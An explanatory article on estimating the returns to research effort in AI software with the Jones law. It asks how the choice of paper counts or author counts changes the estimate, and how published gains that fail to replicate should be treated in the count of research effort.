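# Paper Counts as a Measure of Research Effort in AI, and the Effect of Published Gains That Do Not Replicate

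## What are returns to research effort, and why are papers used to measure them?

Returns to research effort describe how much a technology improves when people put more research into it. Economists have estimated them for seeds, medicines, computer chips and whole economies, and AI forecasters have applied the same method to AI software. Every estimate needs a measure of the technology and a measure of the research effort. Studies of AI often measure effort by counting published papers or the people who wrote them. This is risky because many published improvements in machine learning disappear when someone reruns the comparison on fair terms.

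Suppose that researchers publish 1,000 papers on image recognition in one year, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the year after, while the computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy halves each year, so that efficiency doubles. Research productivity, which economists define as the growth rate of the technology per unit of research, then halves every year, because each doubling of efficiency comes with twice as many papers as the one before. Estimates of the returns to research effort are meant to measure how many times efficiency doubles each time effort doubles. In this example, with effort measured by the number of papers, the returns stay at 1 for as long as the pattern lasts, because effort and efficiency double at the same pace.

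### The Jones law

The usual formula for this relationship goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicted this, and he proposed a modified model that fitted it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate such models, write his law as:

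(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of the technology. For AI software it usually means efficiency, so A doubles if a newer method reaches the same accuracy with half the computing power. dA/dt is the change in A per unit of time, and dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate. I is the research input, or the amount of effort in the period. The constant θ (theta) sets the scale, so measuring I in thousands of papers instead of single papers changes θ but not the exponents.

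The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, doubling them multiplies the rate by only about 1.4, for instance because two teams work on the same idea. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology advances. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that a given research effort produces, and if β = 2, it cuts the growth rate to a quarter. In the older kind of model, β = 0 and λ = 1, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same growth rate forever.

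### Dividing one growth rate by the other

Suppose now that A and I both grow at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the law is then the fixed number g_A, so the product A^(−β) × I^λ cannot change over time either. Its logarithm, λ log I − β log A, stays fixed too. Since log I rises at the rate g_I and log A at the rate g_A, this requires:

λ × g_I − β × g_A = 0

and therefore:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

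This ratio, r, is the returns to research effort. Under steady growth, it is the number of times A doubles each time cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. In the example above, efficiency and papers both double every year, so r = 1. If efficiency had doubled only every two years, r would be 0.5.

The value 1 matters because, if AI systems came to do AI research themselves, doubling their efficiency would also double the research input. With r above 1, each doubling would then arrive sooner than the last. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, derives this threshold for a fixed stock of computing power. It warns that the model overstates this acceleration if progress also depends on running experiments.

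The growth-rate estimate needs only two numbers, but it is exact only when both series grow steadily, and real series often do not. Erdil and colleagues tested it on Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record every trial of a proposed change. They used trials per day as the research input. Trials grew by 23 per cent a year and the program's efficiency by 55 per cent, so the growth-rate estimate of r is 0.55/0.23, or about 2.4. Fitting the full law to the detailed record gave λ ≈ 0.39, β ≈ 0.48 and r ≈ 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The growth-rate estimate was therefore almost three times the fitted value, and above 1 instead of below it. They show that the growth-rate estimate works well for a rising input when λ is large but can mislead when λ is small, as it was here.

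When A and I both grow exponentially at steady rates, the data determine r but cannot separate λ from β, because many pairs of exponents have the same ratio. Estimating how much extra researchers get in each other's way therefore requires data from a period when effort and progress did not both grow steadily.

### Computer chips

The best-known application of these ideas concerns Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats this as steady growth of 35 per cent a year since 1971 and estimates that the research effort behind it was 18 times as large in 2014 as in 1971. The journal version (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) has the same result: doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Because growth held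 constant while effort rose, research productivity fell by the same factor, at an average of 6.8 per cent a year, halving roughly every ten years.

The number of researchers in this result is estimated from research spending. Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung also spend on other products, so the team used patent records to estimate the semiconductor share of their budgets. They then divided total spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which they used as a proxy for a researcher's wage, to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

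Dividing research spending by wages adjusts for the rise in researchers' pay, since a dollar bought far less of a researcher's time in 2014 than in 1971. Spending also covers laboratory equipment and materials, which a headcount would miss. And if firms hire the most able people first, later recruits earn less and add less to the total. Bloom and colleagues gave this last point as a reason to set λ = 1 in their main results, since the wage adjustment already allows for some of the diminishing returns to a larger workforce. With λ = 0.75, the annual fall in research productivity for chips shrank from 6.8 to 5.1 per cent.

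Research productivity can fall steeply even when returns are high. With λ = 1, the chip figures give β ≈ 7/35 = 0.2 and so r ≈ 5, the highest returns among the cases for which Bloom and colleagues estimated β. Research productivity in chips fell so fast because research effort grew so fast. For the United States economy as a whole, they found slow growth, much stronger diminishing returns, and an r of about 0.3.

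The estimate for chips depends on whose spending is counted. The table lists the alternatives Bloom and colleagues tried. Its last column divides the 35 per cent growth in density by the growth in research effort. Because density grew at a constant rate, research productivity fell as fast as research effort grew.

| Research input for chips, 1971–2014 | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity per year | Implied r |
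|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's spending weighted by the semiconductor share of its patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialised firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All spending of chip firms, with conglomerates and newer specialised firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel only, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

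In 1971 Intel was a tiny company with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending, so a series based on Intel alone starts near zero and grows very fast. It is a poor measure of the whole effort behind Moore's law. The choice of whose research to count strongly affects r, which ranges from 2.6 to 7.3 across the rows even though the technology and the years are the same.

### From spending to papers

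Bloom and colleagues could measure research effort on chips because the industry's research spending was on record, but for many technologies it is not. Erdil and colleagues quote them on a case they had to abandon, the falling price of light. Electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and Bloom and colleagues did not know how to build a data series on research effort that would capture them all.

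Medical research spending was hard to divide by disease, so Bloom and colleagues counted publications instead. PubMed, a database of medical literature, tags its entries with standard subject headings, which let them use the number of papers under "Neoplasms" as a measure of the effort against cancer. They noted that other studies had used publications to measure research output, whereas they used them to measure input. The results again depended on which papers were counted. Between 1975 and 2006 the number of cancer papers rose 3.5-fold, while the number reporting clinical trials rose 14-fold. The years of life saved per paper fell by a factor of 1.2 when all cancer papers were counted and by a factor of 4.8 when only those reporting clinical trials were.

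Research effort is even harder to measure in AI than in medicine. Much of the work takes place in private laboratories that do not publish headcounts or budgets for algorithm research, and large technology companies do not separate the cost of making training more efficient from other research in their accounts. Papers, by contrast, are public, and catalogues such as OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly literature, list decades of them with author names and topic labels. Erdil and colleagues could therefore measure effort in computer vision by selecting papers labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning" and counting the different people who had written them. Several estimates of r for AI software use similar author counts. Counting each author once, rather than counting papers, avoids mistaking a rise in papers per person for a rise in the number of researchers.

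Counting papers or their authors is convenient but measures research effort imperfectly. A count of authors gives a senior scientist the same weight as a beginner and leaves out the equipment they use, whereas spending divided by wages gives the senior scientist more weight and includes the equipment. Erdil and colleagues emphasize that a count of researchers can miss the computing power used in experiments, which is also an input to software progress. Companies also keep some results secret, so catalogues of papers omit that research.

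Another difficulty is deciding who counts as part of the field. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues note that one could count the people who work on the leading engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base. Since the estimate of r divides by g_I, the narrow count then gives a lower r for the same progress.

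Erdil and colleagues think it is usually futile to choose an input by testing which one best predicts progress, and their test of figures for the United States economy shows why. They fitted the law to the productivity and researcher numbers for 1948 to 2014 that Bloom and colleagues had assembled. The two series are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 years of data carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent years would. The fit could not rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on progress (p = 0.13). This is weak evidence for the input measure, though hardly evidence that research is useless. Anyone who accepts the estimate of r needs other grounds for believing that the series captures the relevant effort. The data help even less for AI software, where Erdil and colleagues often had only an average rate of progress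 over several years, and they acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the input they chose.

### Illusory gains

In machine learning, there is another reason to doubt paper counts as a measure of research effort, one that hardly arises with budgets: published gains may be illusory. A typical paper introduces a method and reports that it beats an existing one, the baseline, on a standard test. The gain is illusory if it disappears when the baseline is tuned as carefully as the new method, the run is repeated or the test is made fair.

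Suppose a new training method scores 74 per cent on a test and the baseline scores 72. The researchers tried fifty settings for their method and kept the best, but ran the baseline with settings from an older paper. Another team then tries fifty settings for the baseline, which also reaches 74 per cent. The 2-point gain came from the extra tuning, so a laboratory that already tunes its baseline well would gain nothing by switching.

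Chance can have the same effect. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a lucky run can raise a score by itself, but averaging over several runs reduces the advantage. A test can also favour one system, for example when some of its questions were in the new system's training data but not the baseline's.

In the Jones law, a paper with an illusory gain does not change A, but it still adds to the counts of papers and authors, just as a paper with a real gain does.

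## Which estimates for AI rest on counts of papers or authors?

How much such papers distort the estimates for AI depends on who used these counts and what they counted. An early example is *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?*, the 2020 master's thesis of Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*. Clancy describes its method in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an overview of the evidence on research productivity. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the unique authors with papers on a topic in Web of Science, a commercial journal index, and arXiv, an open archive where researchers post papers. He measured progress by results on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as how accurately a program labels a fixed set of images. Computer vision alone had 56 such measures.

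In computer vision, the number of authors rose about tenfold while progress on the benchmarks did not speed up, so improvement per researcher fell to roughly a tenth of its earlier level. Clancy reports the same general pattern for natural language processing (software that handles human language) and for machine learning on graphs (data about networks of linked items).

The new authors may have been working on something other than the benchmarks. Clancy considers this possibility for corn, where research effort had risen between 6-fold and 20-fold with no faster growth in yields. For research to have stayed as productive as before, the share of it aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 per cent, which he finds hard to believe. The same calculation for a tenfold rise gives 90 per cent. In computer vision, the share aimed at benchmarks has probably fallen somewhat, because some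 papers apply existing methods to medical scans or satellite pictures without trying to raise a benchmark score, but a 90 per cent fall would be very large.

Benchmark scores are also flawed as a measure of A because accuracy cannot pass 100 per cent, so progress on such a test must eventually slow, however many people work on it. Efficiency has no such limit, which makes it easier to use in the Jones law.

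### Four fields, four author counts

Erdil and colleagues measured software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. For each field, they used the number of unique authors with papers on the subject in OpenAlex as the research input. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. SAT solvers decide whether any assignment of true and false can satisfy a logical formula. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

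In the table, the median is the middle of the range of plausible values for r under their method, and the interval contains the central 90 per cent of that range. The doubling time for authors is derived from their other figures by multiplying the doubling time for efficiency by the growth-rate estimate of r.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled every | Growth-rate estimate of r | Median r | 90% interval |
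|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1. Epoch AI describes this as not statistically significant, although the interval for SAT solvers begins at 1.28.

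The efficiency figures are rough. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues relied on a claim in the abstract of a paper by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider that better algorithms have had at least as much impact as better hardware. They combined this with Moore's law, under which hardware doubles every two years, to estimate that software efficiency also doubles every two years. Since the claim was "at least as much", the software may have improved faster, and r would then be higher. The figure for linear programming comes from a ninefold gain over 20 years. Each rate is also an average over many problems, and some SAT problems became easier much faster than others.

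Of the fields with estimates, only computer vision and reinforcement learning belong to machine learning, and their estimates measure different things. In computer vision, efficiency means the computing power needed to train a system, while in reinforcement learning it means the amount of experience a program needs before it performs well. Epoch AI points out that neither matches the quantity in the argument about AI doing its own research, which is the computing power needed to run a trained system.

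### What one observation can show

Erdil and colleagues had only one observation of progress for each field, its average rate of improvement over the whole period. The Jones law has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), and their version adds a fourth for the size of random fluctuations in progress. Estimating four unknowns from the data alone takes at least four data points, so they used Bayesian inference, which can also draw on assumptions.

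The method begins with a prior, a spread of values for each unknown that seems reasonable before anyone looks at the data. For both λ and β, Erdil and colleagues chose a prior with a median of 1 and 90 per cent of its weight between 0.08 and 12.7. Because r is λ divided by β, the prior for r also has a median of 1, with 90 per cent of its weight between 0.03 and 37.5, which rules out very little.

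Next, the method calculates how probable the observed improvement would be, given the growth in authors, for each combination of values. It then shifts weight towards the combinations that make the improvement more probable.

In computer vision, efficiency doubled every nine months for ten years, or about 13 times, while the number of authors doubled about nine times. Under steady growth, nine doublings of authors would have produced less than one doubling of efficiency if r were 0.1, and about 90 if r were 10. Both are far from 13, so these values of r lose most of their weight, and the interval for r shrinks to between 0.82 and 2.42.

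The update is much less informative about the separate exponents. In computer vision, the 90 per cent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.1 for β. As under steady growth, the data mainly constrain their ratio.

A single observation is not enough to test whether the law fits, because some combination of parameter values can reproduce whatever growth rate the field had. An author count that missed most of the relevant effort would therefore yield an interval that looked just as reasonable as one from a perfect count. Testing the law requires data not used in the fitting, for example to check whether progress slowed as the law predicts in years when fewer people joined the field.

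The estimate of r also depends on the prior. Erdil and colleagues set the expected starting speed of progress so that authors and efficiency would typically both grow steadily, a pattern they had seen in many fields. This ties the median closely to the growth-rate estimate. They also found that when progress is much slower than the prior predicts, the method tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r. In all four fields the median is below the growth-rate estimate, by about 1 per cent in computer vision and 29 per cent in linear programming.

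As a result, an error in the growth of the author count changes r by almost the same factor, at least in computer vision. If effort there had really doubled every 18 months instead of every 13, the growth-rate estimate would be 2.0 instead of 1.45, and the median would probably rise too. The 90 per cent interval does not include this kind of error, because the calculation assumes the author count is correct.

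Erdil and colleagues write that their results should be useful "conditional on the input choices being good", and that the exercise still demonstrates the method if the choices are poor. Epoch AI gives these four results less weight than the estimate for the Stockfish chess program, for which it had the best data.

### Who gets counted

The author counts depend on the topic labels, called concepts, that OpenAlex attaches to papers. For reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming, Erdil and colleagues took all papers with the one matching concept. For computer vision, they also required the concept "deep learning" (machine learning with many-layered neural networks).

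Requiring the second concept changes who is counted. A researcher who spent 2012 writing programs that recognise objects by their edges and corners, and switched to deep learning in 2015, enters the series in 2015 as if she had just started working on computer vision, though she may have worked the same hours all along. A radiologist who trains a standard network on X-rays in 2022 and publishes the result may also enter the series, although he did nothing to make networks more efficient.

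At one doubling every 13 months, this count of authors would have risen nearly 600-fold between 2012 and 2022. Besiroglu's count for computer vision rose about tenfold. The two counts come from different catalogues and may cover different years, but requiring the deep learning concept probably explains much of the gap.

Suppose that 5,000 people work on image recognition and 100 of them use deep learning. Ten years later there are 10,000 people, of whom 8,000 use it. The broad count has doubled once, while the narrow count has grown 80-fold, or about 6.3 doublings. If efficiency doubled 12 times in those years, the broad count gives r = 12 and the narrow count gives r = 1.9. The estimates differ because most of the field switched to deep learning, which raised the narrow count without raising the broad one.

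The computer-vision estimate measures the efficiency of neural networks, and work on detecting edges and corners may have done little to improve that, which favours the narrow count. But people who switched to deep learning brought skills and test collections from earlier research, which the narrow count omits. The narrow count also starts near zero, as does the chip series based on Intel alone.

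Counts of AI research as a whole face a similar problem. ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, notes that AI papers are especially hard to identify because much of the work takes place in other disciplines or is about applying AI to them. It cites an OECD study that used machine learning to find such papers and found that AI-related publications grew by 10 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 23 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018.

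Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020), at Georgetown University, trained a program to predict the subject tags that authors choose when they post papers to arXiv, using each paper's catalogue entry. They then applied it to larger catalogues, including Web of Science, whose papers do not carry the tags. Their definition of AI research therefore follows what authors on arXiv regard as AI. If authors begin to use an AI tag for work they would once have filed under statistics, a count built this way could grow without any new research effort.

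*Position* (2024) argues that machine learning should publish more negative results. It cites a count with much faster growth, in which papers per month doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 in 2023.

The table below combines these growth rates with the nine-month doubling of efficiency in computer vision. The two broader counts cover far more than computer vision, and the years do not match, so their values of r are not serious estimates for that field. They show how much r can change depending on how broad the count is.

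| Research input | Input doubled every | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Authors on computer vision and deep learning (Erdil and colleagues) | 13 months | 1.45 |
| Machine-learning papers per month (*Position*) | 23 months | 2.6 |
| AI-related publications, 2015–2018 (ITIF) | 40 months | 4.5 |

The broadest count gives an r about three times as high as the narrowest.

### Later estimates

Researchers still use counts of both papers and authors. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. For language models, it starts with the number of published papers in natural language processing, as a stand-in for the number of researchers that also allows for some being more productive than others. The estimates put considerable weight on r being above 1, but their range also includes values below 1, and the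 article describes its measures of research inputs and outputs as very imperfect.

Counting papers allows for differences between researchers, but it assumes that more papers mean more research. A team that splits one project into three short papers is credited with three times as much research as a team that spends two years on one difficult paper.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that Ho and Whitfill used the number of unique authors in a domain as a proxy for research labour. It argues that a headcount can miss differences in ability, since even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. It also warns that existing estimates of r come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so they may credit software research with gains that larger computers made possible.

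*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, also uses an author count to estimate the starting size of the research effort. It cites a report of about 20,000 unique authors of machine-learning papers in 2019 and assumes there are now roughly 50,000 AI researchers. At $100,000 each, they would cost about $5 billion a year. The model's default is $10 billion, with a range from one-fifth of that to five times as much.

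An error in that starting figure matters less for r than an error in the growth of the count. If the true number of researchers is always twice the number counted, only θ changes. If the count includes half the researchers in one year and a quarter of them five years later, the count understates growth and makes r too high.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) measures research input by the number of people employed in occupations relevant to AI research. It uses papers on the output side, converting its measures of technical progress to a common scale of papers published per year. Treating papers as input or as output can give opposite answers. If the same researchers start to write twice as many papers while the technology improves at its old pace, research productivity appears to halve when papers are counted as input and to double when they are counted as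 output.

### Do papers and authors grow at the same rate?

Whether a paper count and an author count give the same r depends on the number of papers per author. A simple identity links the two. If you add up the names on all the papers in a year, you get the number of papers multiplied by the average team size. You get the same total if you multiply the number of unique authors by the average number of papers on which each one appears. So:

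papers per unique author = (papers on which each author appears) / (authors per paper)

For example, 2,000 people could write 1,000 papers with three names on each, if each person appears on an average of 1.5 papers. If teams then grow to six names and each person appears on three papers, both counts stay the same. If each person still appears on only 1.5 papers, the same 1,000 papers require 4,000 people, so the author count doubles.

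Evidence on science as a whole suggests that the number of authors has grown faster than the number of papers. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports that the number of papers per year and the average number of authors per paper have risen steadily. Output per author has fallen on indicators adjusted to give each member of a large team less credit than each member of a small one. The size of the fall varies by field, and computer science is among the fields with higher output on the adjusted measure.

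For AI, it is less clear whether the number of papers per author is rising or falling. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) examined AI preprints (papers posted before formal review) from 2001 to 2019. Established authors wrote more preprints per person over time, with a peak in 2013 that may reflect the arrival of deep learning, while new authors always wrote fewer than established ones. An influx of new authors can therefore lower the average number of papers per author even while established authors write more.

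Team size in AI has risen too. Harrison (2024), in *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, used the Semantic Scholar database to study 5,186 technical papers from 12 long-standing journals and conferences, and 1,422 prominent arXiv papers. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, and rose faster among the arXiv papers. Harrison did not count unique authors, so the data give the team size in the identity above but not how many papers each person appears on.

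Harrison attributes the trend to a growing "burden of knowledge": as a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn, so people specialise and work in larger teams. If he is right, a recent paper takes the work of more people than an older one did, so paper counts understate the growth in effort.

A commenter on the post suggested another cause, that universities now expect students to publish more papers and that collaborating helps them do so. Harrison conceded that he had dismissed cultural explanations too strongly. If the commenter is right, some of the added authors contributed little, and an author count can overstate the growth in effort by including people whom earlier teams would have thanked in a footnote.

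Whether researchers count papers or authors probably matters much less than where they draw the boundary of a field. If papers double every 23 months, unique authors grow 3 percentage points a year faster than papers, and efficiency doubles every nine months, then r ≈ 2.6 using papers and r ≈ 2.4 using authors.

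## Does a paper whose gain is illusory still count as research effort?

It usually does, because the research input in the Jones law is effort, and failed attempts take effort too. If a team works for six months on a new training method and publishes a 2-point gain that later fails to replicate, the team has still spent six months trying to raise A. A paper should be left out of the count only if the work behind it was not an attempt to raise A or took very little effort.

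The estimate for the Stockfish chess program follows this rule because it includes every trial, whether or not the proposed change helped.

### Why failed attempts stay in the count

Suppose a field makes 100 attempts to improve efficiency in one year, and 50 succeed. Ten years later it makes 200 attempts, and again 50 succeed. Each success raises efficiency, A, by the same percentage, so A grows at a steady rate, doubling every five years in this example.

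| | First year | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 200 | 1 doubling |
| Successful attempts | 50 | 50 | none |
| Efficiency (A) | 1 | 4 | 2 doublings |

Counting all attempts gives r = 2, because efficiency doubled twice while effort doubled once. Researchers now need four attempts for each success, up from two. β describes this growing difficulty, and with λ = 1 it equals 0.5.

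If someone deletes the failed attempts, effort appears to have stayed at 50 while efficiency rose fourfold. Progress then seems never to have become harder, so β comes out as zero, and the growth-rate estimate of r has no finite value because it divides by zero. If successes had risen a little, the estimate would be finite but still too high.

Deleting papers whose gains are illusory is a mistake because it leaves a count of successes, which measures output. If every success raises A by the same percentage, successes per year are proportional to the growth rate of A, so the ratio of the two stays the same however hard the subject has become. Patents cause similar confusion. Erdil and colleagues point out that economists use them to measure both input and output.

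Deletion does even more damage where researchers seldom publish failures. Suppose that 100 of the 150 failures in the later year go unpublished and the other 50 are published as illusory gains. The literature then holds 100 papers from 200 attempts, and removing the 50 illusory ones would leave no record of the failures. A count of authors is less vulnerable, since someone with four unpublished failures and one published paper still counts as one researcher.

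### What should come out

Some papers report a gain only because their authors needed a paper. For example, a doctoral student who must publish once more to graduate might add a component to a standard network, change settings until the score beats an old baseline, and never check whether the component helped. He may have worked hard, but the count should exclude his paper because he was not looking for a more efficient method and had almost no chance of finding one.

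A researcher's motive is hard to observe, and a careless but honest team might produce much the same paper. The design of the experiments is a better clue. If the baseline got a reasonable amount of tuning, the experiment could have shown that the new method was useless, so the paper at least tested an idea. If only one result was possible, the work could not have taught anyone how to improve A.

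Career incentives alone do not justify removing a paper from the count. Scientists get credit mainly through citations, which may crowd them into established fields (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026, *Academic Bubbles*). If fifty teams work on the same popular problem to collect citations, much of their work will overlap, but they are still trying to solve it. The Jones law accounts for this overlap through a lower λ, so all fifty teams stay in the count.

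Other papers are dropped from the count because they took almost no effort. A project split into three papers should count once, and text that a language model generated in an afternoon, with no experiment behind it, should count for nearly nothing. Even a low-effort paper may contain a good idea, in which case A rises, but it still represents very little human work. If a machine ran real experiments for the paper, the computing power they used would measure the effort better than the paper count.

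Erdil and colleagues describe a similar distortion in patent counts. A change in patent law can raise the number of applications without any change in research. Because A does not respond, fitting the data then gives a λ that is much too low. A university rule that students must publish more papers could distort paper counts in the same way.

The earlier example therefore needs a much smaller correction than deleting every failure. Suppose all 100 papers in the first year reported attempts to improve A. Of the 200 papers in the later year, 50 report real gains, 110 report honest attempts that failed, 25 exist only to be published and 15 took almost no work. The first two groups count as research effort, so the real share is 160 out of 200, or 80 per cent, although only 25 per cent of the papers report a gain that holds up. Effort rose from 100 to 160, and r is about 3 instead of 2.

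The real share also excludes good work with a different aim, such as the radiologist's paper on X-rays.

### What economists count as input

Economists have argued about similar exclusions in research on computer chips. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object that when a technology improves at a constant rate, the measured fall in research productivity depends entirely on the input series. They show how four adjustments could turn the 18-fold rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues found into a fall. The last column gives the r implied by the remaining growth in effort after each step.

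| Adjustment, applied in turn | Effort in 2014 relative to 1971 | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 times | 5.1 |
| Leave out research on products other than semiconductors | 8 times | 7.3 |
| Leave out semiconductor research for other uses, such as solar cells and sensors | 4 times | about 11 |
| Allow for a fall in researchers' average ability | the same | no finite value |
| Allow for older and more bureaucratic firms | half | negative |

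Only the first adjustment rests on data about the firms, and Bloom and colleagues had made it themselves. The others are assumptions that Guzey and colleagues call "a priori not implausible". They consider it extremely unlikely that the true requirement stayed constant, and present the adjustments as a sign that the 18-fold figure is fragile.

The adjustments for other products and other uses are sound in principle, because they remove work that was not aimed at chip density. It is less clear that other uses took half of semiconductor research by 2014, because Guzey and colleagues only assume that the number of applications doubled.

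The adjustment for older firms is harder to defend as a correction to effort. If bureaucracy makes it twice as hard for engineers to get an idea into production, the engineers still do the work, but the firm gets less for it. The Jones law can represent this as a fall in θ. Subtracting the loss from the input mixes effort with results, just as deleting failed papers does. Bureaucracy still matters for estimating β, because an estimate that holds θ fixed will attribute losses from bureaucracy to the difficulty of the subject.

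### Is every researcher worth the same?

The adjustment for ability determines how much weight each researcher's effort gets. Guzey and colleagues suppose that the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of talent to the 99.25th as the most gifted people moved into software and other fashionable fields. Studies that followed mathematically gifted children suggest that such a shift could cut the number of ideas per person to a quarter of its previous level, if output declines linearly between the groups studied.

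The evidence on researchers as a whole is firmer. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*), Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. Over the same years, researchers rose from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent of the labour force, and college graduates from about 10 to 37 per cent. If most of the people best suited to college and research were already there, the expansion had to draw on weaker candidates.

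Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings. In surveys that interviewed the same graduates more than once, researchers who later left research had earned about 8 per cent less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are weaker than the average researcher. The spread of earnings among graduates also widened after 1960, as it would if colleges had admitted people of more varied ability. Most of the estimated fall in ability comes from this widening. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that they attribute all of it to ability, so if earnings became more unequal for other reasons, the true fall was smaller.

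They also explain why dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 researchers earn $100,000 each, for a total of $10 million. Later there are 600 researchers, half as able on average and earning $50,000 each, for a total of $30 million. Effort measured in ability has tripled, but dividing $30 million by the new average wage gives 600, which is the headcount. The correct divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability, which is still $100,000 in this example and cannot be inferred from the average wage.

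The correction nearly halves β. Ekerdt and Wu put growth in the number of researchers at 2.6 per cent a year and consider a case where total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grows by 1.5 per cent. With λ = 1, β is 2.6/1.5, or about 1.7. Halving average ability over 57 years lowers the annual growth in effort by about 1.2 percentage points, to 1.4 per cent, which reduces β to about 0.93 and raises the implied r from 0.58 to 1.08. The effect is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of workers in research levels off, whereas the crowding losses that λ describes continue as long as the number of researchers grows.

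Patent records show a similar pattern. In an appendix to a later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. Adjusted for the year of each patent, citations were about 43 per cent lower for inventors who started in the 2010s than for those who started in the 1980s. They caution that differences in experience could explain part of the gap.

Machine learning may not follow the national pattern. Its rapid growth has brought in many beginners, which suggests that a headcount overstates the growth in effort and makes r too low. But if the most able people have left chip design for software, as Guzey and colleagues suppose, many of them probably went into AI, and average ability there could have risen. Any weight for ability should come from evidence that does not depend on how a project turned out, such as pay or training, because giving more weight to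 researchers whose papers replicate would make the measure of effort depend on success again.

Researchers still disagree about whether research productivity has fallen at all. EIG, a policy research organisation, reports that Fort and co-authors studied more than four decades of data on American firms' research spending, patents and growth. They found that, if anything, firms now get more ideas per research dollar. They use patents as evidence of ideas, while Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips by density. A patent on an invention that improves nothing can count as an idea in the first approach but not in the second.

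### What a false result costs other people

The Jones law already accounts for useful knowledge, which raises A, and A affects later progress through β. Counting useful knowledge as research input as well would put the same quantity on both sides of the formula. Hours of work are therefore still the better input, though some would object that only useful knowledge should count because researchers cannot build on a false result.

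The objection has more force when it concerns time. A false result can lead other researchers to rebuild the method, test it on their own problems and abandon it weeks later. Economists call such an effect on outsiders a spillover, and here it is negative. One way to put it into the model is to subtract the lost work from the input:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ × A^(−β) × [I × (1 − c × f)]^λ

Here f is the fraction of papers with illusory gains, and c is the amount of other researchers' work that one such paper wastes, relative to the work needed to produce an average paper. With c = 0.2, ten such papers waste as much work as it takes to produce two average papers. If f and c are constant, they reduce the bracket by the same proportion every year and affect only θ.

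Suppose that every failed attempt in the field that went from 100 attempts to 200 was published as a gain, so that f rose from 50 to 75 per cent. With c = 0.2, effective effort grows from 90 to 170, and r is about 2.2 instead of 2. With c = 0.4, it grows from 80 to 140, and r is about 2.5. With c = 1, it stays at 50, just as it would if all the false papers were deleted. Deleting every paper that fails to replicate therefore amounts to assuming that each one wastes as much of other researchers' work as went into it.

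That is probably too high for a typical paper, which few people try to build on. But a few popular false results could waste far more research effort than it took to produce them, so the average may depend on a small number of papers.

A paper that took no effort adds nothing to I, but somebody still has to read it and decide whether to believe it. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks* predicts that evaluation will limit research once papers become easy to produce, and that many of those papers will be good. Sorting the good ones from the rest would also take time.

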